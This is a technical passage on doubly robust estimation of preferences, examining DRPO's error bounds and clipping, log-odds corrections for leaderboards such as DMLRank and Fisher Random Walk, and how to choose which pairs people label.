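### Error bounds and what they assume

Let e_μ be the root mean squared error of the preference model, and e_π that of π̂₀/π₀, the estimated logging policy's probabilities relative to the true ones. Xu and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the mean squared error of their estimate is

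efficiency bound + (e_μ + e_π)/n + e_μ² e_π².

The efficiency bound is the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples without assuming a particular form for the preferences or the logging policy. The second term is extra variance from the errors in the two models, and the last is the squared bias, which again contains the product of those errors. If both errors go to zero and their product shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimate reaches the bound.

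That bound applies when π₀ is unknown. An analyst who knows π₀ can get lower variance by averaging the predictions over many opponents drawn from π₀ instead of using only the two logged answers. For example, when π and π₀ are the same policy, the weighted estimate with known ratios has no variance, but the doubly robust estimate still varies a little with which opponents were logged. In the two-answer example, using the known π₀ would reduce the variance by only about 1%.

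The most important assumption is that the importance ratios have a fixed upper limit. The bound treats this limit as a constant, but the proof shows how the error depends on it. If the largest ratio is 100, the squared product of errors is multiplied by 10,000. With e_μ = e_π = 0.1, that term is about 1, which is useless for estimating a probability. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem guarantees little for long answers, whose ratios can be enormous.

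To train a policy, Xu and colleagues maximize the doubly robust estimate minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which here is the estimated logging policy. They call this doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). They also bound how far the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible, assuming the Bradley–Terry model holds. The error of the fitted reward model is written e_r, and the bounds for the three methods differ mainly in one term.

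| Method | Term from errors in the fitted models |
|---|---|
| PPO with a fitted reward model | e_r |
| DPO | e_π |
| DRPO | e_r · e_π |

If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), DRPO's bound shrinks like n^(−1/2), while the other two shrink only like n^(−1/4). A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error, but Xu and colleagues give cases where the other methods' errors are this large. For instance, if the reference policy is wrong by a fixed amount, DPO's error can stay at a fixed level however much data it gets.

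All three bounds also contain √(v/n), where v measures how flexible the class of policies is. A language model with a billion parameters probably has a v far larger than the number of comparisons, so this term alone would make the bounds uninformative. The DPO bound also requires stricter conditions, including a minimum probability for every possible answer. The theory therefore explains well why multiplying the errors helps, but it is a weak basis for predicting which method will perform best on a real dataset.

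### An experiment with a known answer

The film-review experiment mentioned earlier tests the estimator against a known answer. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on film reviews and had it complete reviews from their first five words. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert a sentiment classifier's scores into preference probabilities, then drew labels at random from those probabilities. They then trained a second model with DPO, and its true total preference over the first was 0.681.

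They estimated this value with four combinations of models. The right preference model was the classifier itself, and the wrong one drew a random number between 0 and 1. The right reference policy was the model that wrote the answers, and the wrong one was the same model before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the estimate with both models wrong had by far the largest error and hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons. With both right, the error was close to zero by 1,500 comparisons.

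The table gives mean squared errors from a repeat with a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Preference model | Reference policy | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 | n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

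In the third row, the error keeps falling roughly in proportion to 1/n, as the theory predicts, but it is about 20 times as large as when both models are right. A good preference model protects the estimate from bias when the ratios are wrong, but wrong ratios can still increase its variance.

The second row fits the theory less well because the error levels off near 0.017. The paper gives no reason, but clipping is a likely one, since the ratios were capped at 100 when the reference policy was right and 40 when it was wrong. The random preference model predicts 0.5 on average, so the weighted correction has to supply the whole difference between 0.5 and the true value. If that value was again about 0.68, an error of 0.017 means the correction fell short by around 70%.

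These models are also extreme cases. A real preference model falls between the exact source of the labels and a random number generator, and both of its errors would usually be smaller than those of the wrong models here.

### Summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues also trained language models with DRPO on two public datasets of human comparisons. They used a 1-billion-parameter model for summaries of Reddit posts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for Anthropic's dialogue data. They tried DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model and with a general one that doesn't assume a single score per answer.

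AI models judged the results. The main text describes the judge for both tasks as based on GPT-4o, while the appendix names the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On summaries, both versions of DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO. On dialogue, the general version did best, but the Bradley–Terry version won only 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO.

Xu and colleagues ran a further test on dialogue using AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. This benchmark normally compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, but all the trained models scored poorly on that comparison, so they were compared with the model before preference training instead. Slides by Xu, Ye and colleagues, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, list the results by method. The table shows these percentages next to those for summaries. DRPO used the Bradley–Terry model for summaries and the general model for dialogue.

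| Method | DRPO's win rate against it, summaries | Its length-adjusted win rate against the starting model, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 72.5 | 92.2 |
| rDPO | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| DRPO | – | 86.4 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 85.1 |
| DPO | – | 83.9 |
| RSO | 69.5 | 80.6 |
| IPO | 98.5 | 78.3 |
| ORPO | 57.5 | 75.9 |
| CPO | 90.0 | 73.6 |

On dialogue, DRPO does about as well as rDPO and cDPO, two variants of DPO designed for mislabelled comparisons. It trails Dr. DPO, a third such variant, by almost six points, a gap that chance would not easily explain. Xu and colleagues expect that DRPO would improve with a preference model that allows for mislabelling, but they didn't test this.

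The results on summaries look stronger but also have problems. The win rates are all multiples of half a point, which would fit 200 comparisons per rival. If so, each has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, and the 57.5% win rate against ORPO is barely distinguishable from 50%. DPO and its variants mostly ran with default settings, so the 98.5% win rate against IPO may be due to unsuitable settings as much as to a better method.

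The judge's instructions also favoured the shorter summary whenever it was clear, and the judge could miss factual errors. In one published example, a woman writes that a friend took private photos from her phone, but in DRPO's winning summary, her boyfriend sent the pictures. The judge praised this summary for its clarity and didn't mention the mistake. The verdict may still be right, because DPO's summary was hard to understand.

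The theory also requires the preference model to be independent of the comparisons used for the correction. In these experiments, the preference models and the policies seem to have been trained on the same datasets, and the paper doesn't mention cross-fitting.

### Clipping in the code

DRPO's theorems use unclipped ratios, but its training code clips every ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5. Xu and colleagues call this a "fairly casual" choice, meant only to reduce variance.

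To see what a cap does, replace the weight p/q in the doubly robust estimate with min(p/q, U). Pairs below the cap are unaffected. For a pair with weight w above the cap, the correction recovers only the fraction U/w of the model's error, so

bias = −Σ p(a) · [1 − U/w(a)] · [μ(a) − μ̂(a)], summed over the pairs with w(a) > U.

This is again a product, with the share of the weight that clipping removes in place of the propensity error. In the four-pair example with a cap of 5 on 1/q, pair 3 loses a quarter of its weight and pair 4 three quarters. If the model predicts 0.6 everywhere, the bias is

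−0.25 · (0.25 · 0.20 + 0.75 · 0.35) = −0.08,

compared with −0.23 for clipped weights without a model. The last three columns of the table give the root mean squared error.

| Estimator | Expected estimate | Variance per comparison | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.738 | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Weights only, clipped | 0.509 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
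| Doubly robust, μ̂ = 0.6 | 0.738 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Doubly robust, μ̂ = 0.6, clipped | 0.659 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With the constant model, clipping at a fixed cap lowers the error for up to 36 comparisons, twice as many as without a model. With more comparisons, the added bias outweighs the reduction in variance.

The cap of 2.5 in DRPO's code is strict. The summaries had at most 128 tokens. If each token's ratio varies as in the earlier example with 500 tokens, and the log-ratios are again normally distributed, the cap affects about 8% of 128-token answers in the data and 40% of those the target policy would write. The correction also becomes zero when both answers' ratios exceed the cap. For example, ratios of 50 and 3 should give a large correction, but both are clipped to 2.5.

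DRPO as implemented therefore relies on its preference model more than the theorems imply. If that model is wrong, the clipped correction removes only part of the resulting error, even if the reference policy is correct.

Answers whose ratios are clipped still affect training, however, because the code treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number that multiplies ln π.

The first part of the objective has a different source of noise. For each prompt, the code samples two or three new answers and multiplies each answer's gradient by its predicted preference probability. Subtracting ½ from each probability would leave the average gradient unchanged and usually reduce the variance.

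### Evidence from clicks and crowdsourcing

Clicks on search results pose a similar problem because they depend on position as well as preference. People mostly click on the results they look at, which tend to be near the top. Oosterhuis built a doubly robust estimator for this setting and tested it with simulated clicks on three large search datasets, measuring the expected number of clicks on results that people prefer.

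When the page showed five results, the doubly robust method did at least as well with a million rankings as plain weighting did with a billion. With a million rankings, the direct method, which uses the model alone, achieved about 85% of the doubly robust method's improvement over plain weighting on two of the datasets, but only about a quarter on the third, Istella.

The doubly robust method was also less sensitive to clipping. When the clipping threshold was 1,000 times the usual one, plain weighting performed much worse, while the doubly robust method got only slightly worse on two datasets and somewhat more so on Istella. Oosterhuis proves that the doubly robust method's bias is no larger than that of plain weighting if the assumed click behaviour is correct and every prediction lies between zero and twice the true value. This agrees with the formula for clipping, where the model's error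 replaces μ.

He proves the same for the variance, but his variance formula adds up the items separately and ignores how they affect each other. In the four-pair example, drawing one pair rules out the others, so the condition isn't quite enough. The model that predicted 0 for pair 4 satisfies it but still had a higher variance than plain weighting.

With 10,000 rankings or fewer, the doubly robust method sometimes performed poorly, and on two of the datasets a deliberately biased weighting method had higher average scores.

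Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, use the same idea to save money on labels. They estimate the average vote an item would get if every worker labelled it. They train a model to imitate each worker, ask a random sample of the real workers, and use the real answers to correct the imitations. In the partial results they report, which use simulated workers, this method was more accurate than plain weighting at the same cost on most datasets.

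If workers always give the same answer to the same item, imitators that agree with them 90% of the time reduce the variance by about a factor of ten. Human preferences are less predictable. In the four-pair example, even a perfect model reduces the variance only from 1.19 to 0.20.

Liu and Wang derive the same kind of bias formula for clipping and propose a rule for choosing the cap. With m workers, the cap on the inverse propensities should be close to the number of workers whose inverse propensities exceed it, divided by √m. If the sampling plan asks 40 of 50 workers with probability 0.5 and the other ten with probability 0.05, the rule gives a cap of 2. When workers are consistent and every imitator is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, this cap lowers the root mean squared error by about a quarter. The rule can be applied without knowing the imitators' accuracy, because their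 error affects the bias and the standard deviation equally.

### When both models are wrong

In practice, both models are usually wrong to some extent. Joseph Kang and Joseph Schafer's *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2007) is the best-known warning about this. They simulated a survey with about half of the answers missing, and fitted both models using distorted versions of the variables that determined the answers and who responded. Both models looked reasonable by the usual checks, but none of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than predicting the missing answers with a regression.

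Robins and colleagues replied that a few very large weights caused the trouble, and proposed doubly robust estimators whose estimates stay within the range of the data. They also argued that the simulation happened to suit regression, and that regression did worse when they reversed which answers were missing. Greg Ridgeway and Daniel McCaffrey recommended more flexible models for the propensities.

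The product formula shows when the correction increases bias. On any one pair, the direct method has a bias of −p(μ − μ̂), and the doubly robust estimate multiplies its size by |q/q̂ − 1|. This factor is below 1 when the analyst overstates the propensity, so the correction still helps, but it is above 1 and has no upper limit when the analyst understates the propensity by more than half.

Suppose the model predicts 0.85 for pair 4 instead of 0.95, and the analyst believes q is 0.0125 instead of 0.05, which makes the weight 20 instead of 5. The direct method then has a bias of −0.025, the doubly robust estimate has a bias of +0.075, and plain weighting has a bias of +0.71.

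Something similar may have happened in the film-review experiment. With both models wrong, the mean squared error at 3,000 comparisons was 0.046. A constant estimate of ½ would have had an error of about 0.033 if the true value was again near 0.68. The random preference model predicts ½ on average, so correcting it with the wrong ratios probably made the estimate worse.

Clipping can protect against this kind of failure. As long as the clipped weight is less than twice the correct one, the correction reduces the model's bias on that pair. A cap that looks harmful when the propensities are known may therefore help when they are guesses, despite the bias it adds. But clipping can't guarantee a good estimate, because the errors on different pairs can add up or cancel.

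Double robustness also applies only to the two models in the formula. Oosterhuis's method still needs the right assumptions about how position affects clicks, and when he deliberately used wrong ones, all the methods he compared performed much worse. The doubly robust method did best when the assumptions were badly wrong, but with moderate errors it was sometimes no better than the direct method.

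An analyst can check for some of these problems by comparing the doubly robust estimate with the direct one. If they differ by much more than sampling error, the preference model is wrong on the target mix, the weights are wrong, or both. The average weight helps tell these cases apart because it should be close to 1 when the propensities are right. If it is far from 1, the correction is no more trustworthy than the model's predictions.

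## Correcting ranking and reward scores on the log-odds scale

A doubly robust estimate of a win rate adds weighted residuals to a model's predictions. Leaderboards and reward models mostly use log-odds instead of win rates, and on that scale each residual needs a second weight.

### Why averaging predicted log-odds is biased

The obvious way to estimate an average log-odds is to fit a preference model, convert each prediction μ̂ into log-odds, and average. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate.

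The model's errors carry over to the log-odds, and the conversion magnifies them on lopsided pairs. If a model predicts 0.90 for pair 4 when the true probability is 0.95, its log-odds are 2.20 instead of 2.94.

The other problem is that errors that cancel as probabilities don't cancel as log-odds. A model that is equally likely to predict 0.92 or 0.98 for pair 4 averages the correct probability, 0.95, but its average log-odds is 3.17 instead of 2.94. The log-odds curve bends upwards above ½, so an overestimate raises the log-odds more than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

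Both problems shrink as the model improves, but a flexible model's error often falls more slowly than sampling noise. The estimate's bias can then be much larger than its apparent standard error.

### The first-order correction

Write F(μ) = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) for the log-odds. When μ̂ is close to μ,

F(μ) ≈ F(μ̂) + F′(μ̂) · (μ − μ̂), with F′(μ̂) = 1/(μ̂(1 − μ̂)).

The derivative F′ is the inverse of the slope of the logistic function. We don't know μ − μ̂, but the residual Z − μ̂ equals it on average, and the propensity weight makes the observed pairs stand in for the target. This gives

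V̂ = Σₐ p(a) F(μ̂(a)) + (1/n) Σ [p(A)/q(A)] · [1/(μ̂(A)(1 − μ̂(A)))] · (Z − μ̂(A)).

If the predictions are right, the products of the two weights are those calculated earlier, from 2 for pair 1 to 105 for pair 4. With 1,000 rounds, a loss by the favourite in pair 4 lowers the estimate by 0.10, while a win raises it by 0.005. The platform collects about 50 labels on that pair, and only two or three are losses, so the correction depends heavily on a few people.

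The next table shows what the correction does on average for pair 4, whose true log-odds are 2.94.

| Prediction μ̂ | Its log-odds | Weight 1/(μ̂(1−μ̂)) | After correction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 7.8 | 2.52 | −1.21 | −0.43 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 11.1 | 2.75 | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 21.1 | 2.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 51.0 | 2.36 | +0.95 | −0.58 |
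| 0.99 | 4.60 | 101.0 | 0.55 | +1.65 | −2.39 |

The correction follows a straight line from the predicted point, but the log-odds curve gets steeper as the prediction approaches 1. Correcting a cautious prediction always moves it towards the truth but stops short, while correcting an overconfident one overshoots. Once the prediction exceeds about 0.986, the corrected value is further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

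Overconfidence also increases the variance. With correct predictions for all four pairs, the variance is 30.4 per comparison. It rises to about 161 if the model predicts 0.98 for pair 4, and falls to about 12 if the model predicts 0.90.

### Known propensities are no longer enough

For the average preference, correct propensities made the doubly robust estimate unbiased, however bad the model was. The table above also assumes correct propensities, yet errors remain. The part that the straight line misses is roughly

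−(μ̂ − ½)(μ − μ̂)²/(μ̂(1 − μ̂))².

This leftover bias shrinks with the square of the model's error, so it eventually becomes negligible next to the sampling noise if that error falls faster than n^(−1/4). This condition applies even to a platform that draws every pair at random and knows each q exactly. If the propensities are also wrong, the product of the two models' errors, multiplied by F′, adds to the bias.

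### Scores as functions of preference probabilities

Frauen and colleagues generalise this correction in a framework called DMLRank, presented at the 2026 ICML conference. They define a model's score as the average over prompts of F(μ(X)), where μ(X) contains the preference probabilities of all pairs for prompt X, and F can be any smooth function chosen in advance. Three choices are:

- The average win rate, or Borda score.
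- The Bradley–Terry projection, which finds the scores whose differences come closest, in squared error, to the log-odds of all pairs. With K models, each score is the sum of the model's log-odds against the others, divided by K.
- Rank centrality, which imagines a visitor who keeps moving from one model to another, more often to models that tend to beat the current one. The score is the share of time spent at each model.

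None of these scores assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, and none depends on how often the platform showed each pair. In the earlier example with three items, people preferred A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 60%. The three scores are then:

| Item | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry projection | Rank centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.367 |
| B | 0.35 | −0.60 | 0.260 |
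| C | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.373 |

Rank centrality puts C first, although A beats both other items. The random walk can't stay at A, and 80% of its moves from A lead to C. If the walk could stay put, and did so more often at strong items, A would rank first. So it's worth testing a score on a few simple cases before using it for a leaderboard.

The correction comes from the efficient influence function, which gives the contribution of a single record to the estimation error. For a score θ it is

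F(μ(X)) − θ + Σ (S/q) · J · (Y − μ(X)),

summed over pairs, where S is 1 if the pair was labelled and 0 if not, Y is the label, and J is the derivative of F with respect to that pair's preference probability. The estimator averages the plug-in score and the weighted residuals over all records. Under the conditions above, no well-behaved estimator has a lower large-sample variance without further assumptions. The variance of the same expression gives the confidence intervals.

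The three scores differ only in J. With 20 models, the derivative of a model's average win rate with respect to one of its preference probabilities (for one order of the two answers) is 1/38, or 0.026, whatever the probability. For the Bradley–Terry projection, the derivative is 0.10 at a probability of 0.5, 0.53 at 0.95 and 2.5 at 0.99, and it has no upper limit. The derivative for rank centrality can also become very large, but only when some model hardly ever loses to any other.

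Frauen and colleagues use cross-fitting and draw on an AI judge without assuming it is accurate. The judge's prediction is an input to the preference model, along with the prompt and the names of the two models, so the preference model can learn how much to rely on the judge. In simulations with 2,000 prompts, more accurate judges lowered the error of all three scores. This approach should be especially useful for log-odds, because putting a judge's prediction of 0.99 straight into the formula when the true value is 0.95 would cause a large error.

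### Accuracy and coverage in simulations

The main test used three simulated models whose comparisons could end in a win, a loss or a tie. The table shows average errors over 100 runs and coverage, which is the share of runs in which the intervals contained the true scores. The target coverage is 95%.

| Score | Estimator | Error, 1,000 prompts | 2,000 | 3,000 | Coverage, 1,000 prompts | 2,000 | 3,000 |
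|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | Plug-in | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Average win rate | Corrected | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Bradley–Terry | Plug-in | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Corrected | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | Plug-in | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Rank centrality | Corrected | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 91% | 95% | 95% |

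The correction cuts the error by about half or more and turns useless intervals into reasonable ones. The exception is the Bradley–Terry intervals, whose coverage averages 88% across three results, against a target of 95%. Frauen and colleagues describe coverage as close to the target, and a single figure of 90% from 100 runs could be chance. But if the runs at different sample sizes are independent, 300 runs would almost never average as low as 88% when the true coverage is 95%. A likely cause is the squared error that the straight-line approximation misses, since average win rates don't have this error.

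The simulation was also easier than most real data. It kept the probability of each outcome above 0.05, so if a tie counts as half a win, the curvature weight could not exceed about 14. The formula for the selection probabilities kept them between 0.27 and 0.37, so the propensity weights were nearly equal. The experiment therefore supports the correction for errors in the preference model, but it hardly tests what happens when some pairs are rarely selected.

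A second simulation added a cyclic pattern to the preferences among four models, so that no set of Bradley–Terry scores fitted them. Frauen and colleagues compared the plug-in estimate, the corrected projection, and a version of the correction that assumes the Bradley–Terry model. The Bradley–Terry version had the smallest error when there was no cyclic pattern, and the corrected projection did best when there was one. They don't say how strong the pattern has to be before the corrected projection does better.

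### The Chatbot Arena reanalysis

When Frauen and colleagues applied the method to 32,980 conversations from Chatbot Arena, the corrected and plug-in scores gave broadly similar rankings, but the plug-in intervals had almost no width. A plug-in interval reflects how much the predicted scores vary between prompts but leaves out the errors in the predictions. The same happened with 2,396 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of human judgements on six models. Replacing word counts with text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) left the Chatbot Arena results much the same.

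The true scores are unknown, so the reanalysis can't show whether the corrected intervals are accurate. The problem is also harder than the main simulation because the average propensity of an ordered pair of models is about 0.3%, a hundred times smaller than in the simulation.

How ties are counted also affects the scores. With the software's default weights for four response categories, if "tie" replaces "both good", a tie counts as a full win for both models, while "both bad" counts as a win for neither. If the reanalysis used these defaults, its scores partly measure how good the answers were, not only which was better.

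### Spreading the correction over a graph

DMLRank corrects each pair's log-odds using labels on that pair. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) assumes the Bradley–Terry model, with scores that may vary by prompt, so it can also use labels on other pairs.

The target is the average score gap between two items, A and B, over a chosen set of prompts. If people compared A and B directly, the correction is the residual divided by σ′, as before. If they only compared each with a third item, C, the gap is the sum of the gaps from A to C and from C to B, and we can correct each of these with its own residuals. A larger graph has many such paths from A to B, so the method averages the correction over all of them.

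The weights for this average come from a random walk that starts at A, moves to a neighbouring item with probability proportional to σ′ (the Fisher information of a label on that pair), and stops when it first reaches B. The weight on each link's residual is the expected net number of times the walk crosses that link, divided by the link's σ′. Crossings in opposite directions cancel.

The walk uses a link in proportion to its σ′, and the correction then divides by σ′, so the factors cancel and leave the difference between two numbers, one for each item. Zhang and colleagues explain this with an electrical circuit in which every compared pair is a wire with conductance σ′. Current enters at A and leaves at B, and the numbers are the voltages. The part of the variance that comes from people's choices is proportional to the resistance between A and B. Computing the voltages also takes much less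 computation than computing a separate weight for every pair.

Since no voltage drop in the circuit can exceed the drop from A to B, a lopsided link can't receive an extreme weight if there is a good route around it. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time, while A beats C and C beats B 81% of the time. These rates fit the Bradley–Terry model. A platform shows A–B in 5% of rounds and the other two pairs in 47.5% each. Zhang and colleagues give all compared pairs the same number of labels, but we can allow for unequal numbers by using q · σ′ as the conductance.

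| How the gap between A and B is estimated | Weight on an A–B residual | Variance per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on A–B only | 421 | 421 |
| Labels on A–C and C–B only | 0 | 28 |
| Both routes, weighted by the walk | 26 | 26 |

About 94% of the current flows through C. An unweighted maximum likelihood fit would rely on the two routes in the same proportion, which agrees with the earlier argument that a correct model needs no propensity weights.

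The DMLRank version that assumes the Bradley–Terry model doesn't take full advantage of this, because its printed formula still divides each residual by the pair's propensity. Frauen and colleagues present the formula as efficient, but it is efficient only if all pairs have the same propensity, which was nearly true in their simulations. In this example, its variance is 73, compared with 190 for the projection without the assumption and 26 for the walk.

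### What the random walk method proves and tests

Zhang and colleagues prove that the variance approaches the lowest possible value for this model as the number of items grows, if the graph has enough links. They allow any method of fitting the scores, including deep neural networks, but the fit must be very accurate. With 20 items all compared with each other, the mean squared error of the fitted scores must be well below 1/8,000, ignoring constants. That means a typical error below about 0.01 on the log-odds scale, which would take a great many labels to achieve.

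The simulations had 20 to 80 items and 500 to 2,000 comparisons for each compared pair. Over 100 runs, coverage was close to 95% in every setting. When the scores depended on a single prompt feature in a simple way, the correction changed the error little. When they depended on 50 features in a nonlinear way, the corrected estimate had about the same bias as the plug-in estimate but clearly less variance. The correction could reduce variance because the neural network's fit was noisy.

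These simulations didn't include very lopsided pairs. In the simpler setting, no score gap exceeded 2, so the curvature weight stayed below 10. The gap between the two items of interest in that setting was at most 0.5.

In a test on real models, GPT-4 judged the answers of five language models to medical and biological questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. It judged every pair of models 100 times per question, on 100 questions in each of five topics. GPT-4o ranked first on every topic. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the analysis with only five of the ten pairs, arranged in a ring, and found fewer significant differences, because removing pairs raises the resistance between models in the circuit. If all links are equally informative, the resistance between any two models is 0.4 in the full graph, but on the ring it is 0.8 between neighbours and 1.2 between the others.

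The significance levels probably overstate the evidence that the results hold for new questions. The variance formula assumes that each comparison uses its own randomly drawn question, but the comparisons come from only 100 questions per topic, and judging the same question again provides no information about other questions.

The paper also reweights comparisons from one topic to represent another. Reweighted results for clinical knowledge closely matched the direct results for college medicine, a similar topic, but not those for medical genetics. Reweighting adds an importance ratio to the correction, and the printed variance formula uses this ratio where it should use its square. If the ratio is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, standard errors from the formula are up to 22% too small.

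### Ways to limit the curvature weight

The simplest remedy is to bound the predicted probabilities, for example by raising predictions below 0.10 to 0.10 and lowering those above 0.90 to 0.90. Frauen and colleagues truncate probabilities to avoid infinite log-odds, but a loose bound does little to reduce the variance, because the weight can still reach 1,001 with a bound of 0.999.

If we bound the predictions and keep the correction, the target is still the average log-odds. In the four-pair example, a bound of 0.90 without the correction would lower the estimate by 0.19. The correction restores about three-quarters of that amount. The table assumes the model is correct up to the bound. Its last three columns give the root mean squared error.

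| Bound on μ̂ | Expected estimate | Variance per comparison | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 30.4 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.055 |
| 0.90 | 1.25 | 11.8 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.059 |
| 0.80 | 1.14 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

As with clipped weights, the best bound loosens as the dataset grows. Bounding also protects against overconfident models. A prediction of 0.99 for pair 4 left an error of −2.39 after the correction, but with a bound of 0.90 the error would be −0.19.

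Another option is to change the target by capping each pair's log-odds at 2.20, the log-odds of 0.90. The derivative for pair 4 is then zero, and its labels are needed only to establish that its log-odds exceed the cap. The estimate has low variance, but the target falls from 1.29 to 1.11 and no longer distinguishes a 95% favourite from a 99% favourite.

The last column of the next table compares how many labels it takes to show that model A is better than model B, because the variances of scores on different scales aren't comparable. The label counts are based on large-sample variances and scaled so that the first row is 100.

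| Remedy | Quantity estimated | Value | Variance per comparison | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average log-odds | 1.29 | 30.4 | 100 |
| Bound the predictions at 0.90 | Average log-odds, with a small bias | 1.25 | 11.8 | 42 |
| Bound the target at 0.90 | Average of limited log-odds | 1.11 | 4.1 | 18 |
| Report win rates | Average preference | 0.74 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Assume that a grader's score gaps are right up to a common factor | Average log-odds, if the assumption holds | 1.29 | 15.0 | 49 |

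Win rates need a fifth as many labels as log-odds and are easier to explain. But they measure something different, and the ranking can change. If one model beats its two rivals 99% and 40% of the time, and another beats them 80% and 62% of the time, the second has the higher average win rate (0.71 against 0.695). The first has the higher average log-odds (2.09 against 0.94), mostly because it loses to one rival only 1% of the time. I would report win rates unless the difference between winning 95% and 99% of the time matters.

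A reward model has to score individual answers, so it often can't use win rates instead. If we assume the Bradley–Terry model, we can use close pairs to determine the score gaps of lopsided ones, as in the circuit. If that assumption is wrong, the fitted scores depend on which pairs people happened to compare.

### When the logistic curve is wrong

The weight 1/(μ(1 − μ)) comes from the logistic curve, and none of these corrections can show whether people's choices follow that curve. Suppose 10% of people click at random. The observed preference probability for pair 4 falls from 0.95 to 0.905, which lowers its log-odds from 2.94 to 2.25. The log-odds for pair 2 fall from 0.85 to 0.75. A debiased estimate converges to the log-odds of the observed choices, so it understates the large gap in pair 4 by 23% and the small gap in pair 2 by 11%.

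Kallus (2025, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*) trains language models without assuming a particular curve. One of his methods starts, as DPO does, from the score gap that a candidate policy implies for each comparison. It estimates the curve by regressing the labels on those gaps, then chooses the policy that makes the labels most probable. He designs the objective so that small errors in the estimated curve affect the result only through their squares.

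This works because the best policy within a fixed distance of the reference policy depends on the relative sizes of the reward gaps, not on their scale, so doubling every reward leaves that policy unchanged. But the data no longer determine the rewards in log-odds units, so the method can't provide an average log-odds for a leaderboard.

The method addresses bias from a wrong curve, but not variance from rare pairs. Kallus assumes that the data cover every pair of answers the reference policy might write, and that the ratio of a pair's probability under that policy to its probability in the data is bounded. Drawing both answers independently from the reference policy guarantees this. If the data are old comparisons of another model's answers, the ratio can be very large, and estimating the curve does not reduce it.

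## Choosing which pairs people label

Clipping and self-normalisation reduce the variance after the labels are collected, but both add some bias. A platform that picks its own pairs can also reduce the variance beforehand, by changing the propensities q. Inverse-propensity weights keep the estimate unbiased as long as every pair has a positive q, so the platform can choose the values of q that minimise the variance.

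### The best plan for a fixed budget

Suppose the target is Σ p(a)F(μ(a)), where F leaves μ unchanged for the average preference and converts it to log-odds for the average log-odds. Write s = √(μ(1 − μ)) for the standard deviation of a label. With an accurate preference model, the corrected estimates have a variance of

n · Var = Σ p² F′² s² / q.

If a label on pair a costs c(a), then n labels cost about n Σ qc. Multiplying the variance by the cost removes n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit:

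Var × cost = (Σ p² F′² s² / q) · (Σ qc) ≥ (Σ p |F′| s √c)².

The right-hand side doesn't contain q, so no plan can beat it. The two sides are equal when

q ∝ p · |F′| · s / √c.

A pair should therefore appear more often if the target depends on it strongly or its labels are noisy, and less often if its labels are expensive. Its frequency should fall with the square root of the cost, so a pair whose labels cost four times as much should appear half as often. With F′ = 1 and equal costs, this is the rule Jerzy Neyman published for surveys in 1934.

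The table applies it to the four pairs, with equal costs.

| Plan | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Variance, average preference | Variance, average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's propensities | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.20 | 30.4 |
| Equal propensities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.17 | 9.0 |
| Best for average preference | 32% | 29% | 25% | 14% | 0.16 | 12.9 |
| Best for average log-odds | 18% | 19% | 22% | 41% | 0.21 | 7.9 |

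For the average preference, F′ is 1 for every pair, so q is proportional to s. Pair 4 gets the fewest labels because its outcome is the easiest to predict. For the average log-odds, F′ is 1/s², so q is proportional to 1/s and pair 4 gets the most labels. Each plan works poorly for the other target. The best plan for log-odds gives a slightly less precise estimate of the average preference than the platform's original propensities.

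Equal propensities come within 7% of the lowest variance for the average preference and within 14% for the average log-odds. Most of the gain comes from labeling pair 4 more often, and fine-tuning the propensities adds little. I would start with equal propensities unless the labels differ a lot in cost or many pairs are very lopsided.

The best plan also depends on the estimator. Plain inverse-propensity weighting has no model to predict the wins on pair 4, so its variance is lowest when q is proportional to p√μ. That plan shows pair 4 most often, in 29% of rounds, and gives a variance of 0.18. With the plan that shows pair 4 in only 14% of rounds, the variance would be 0.33.

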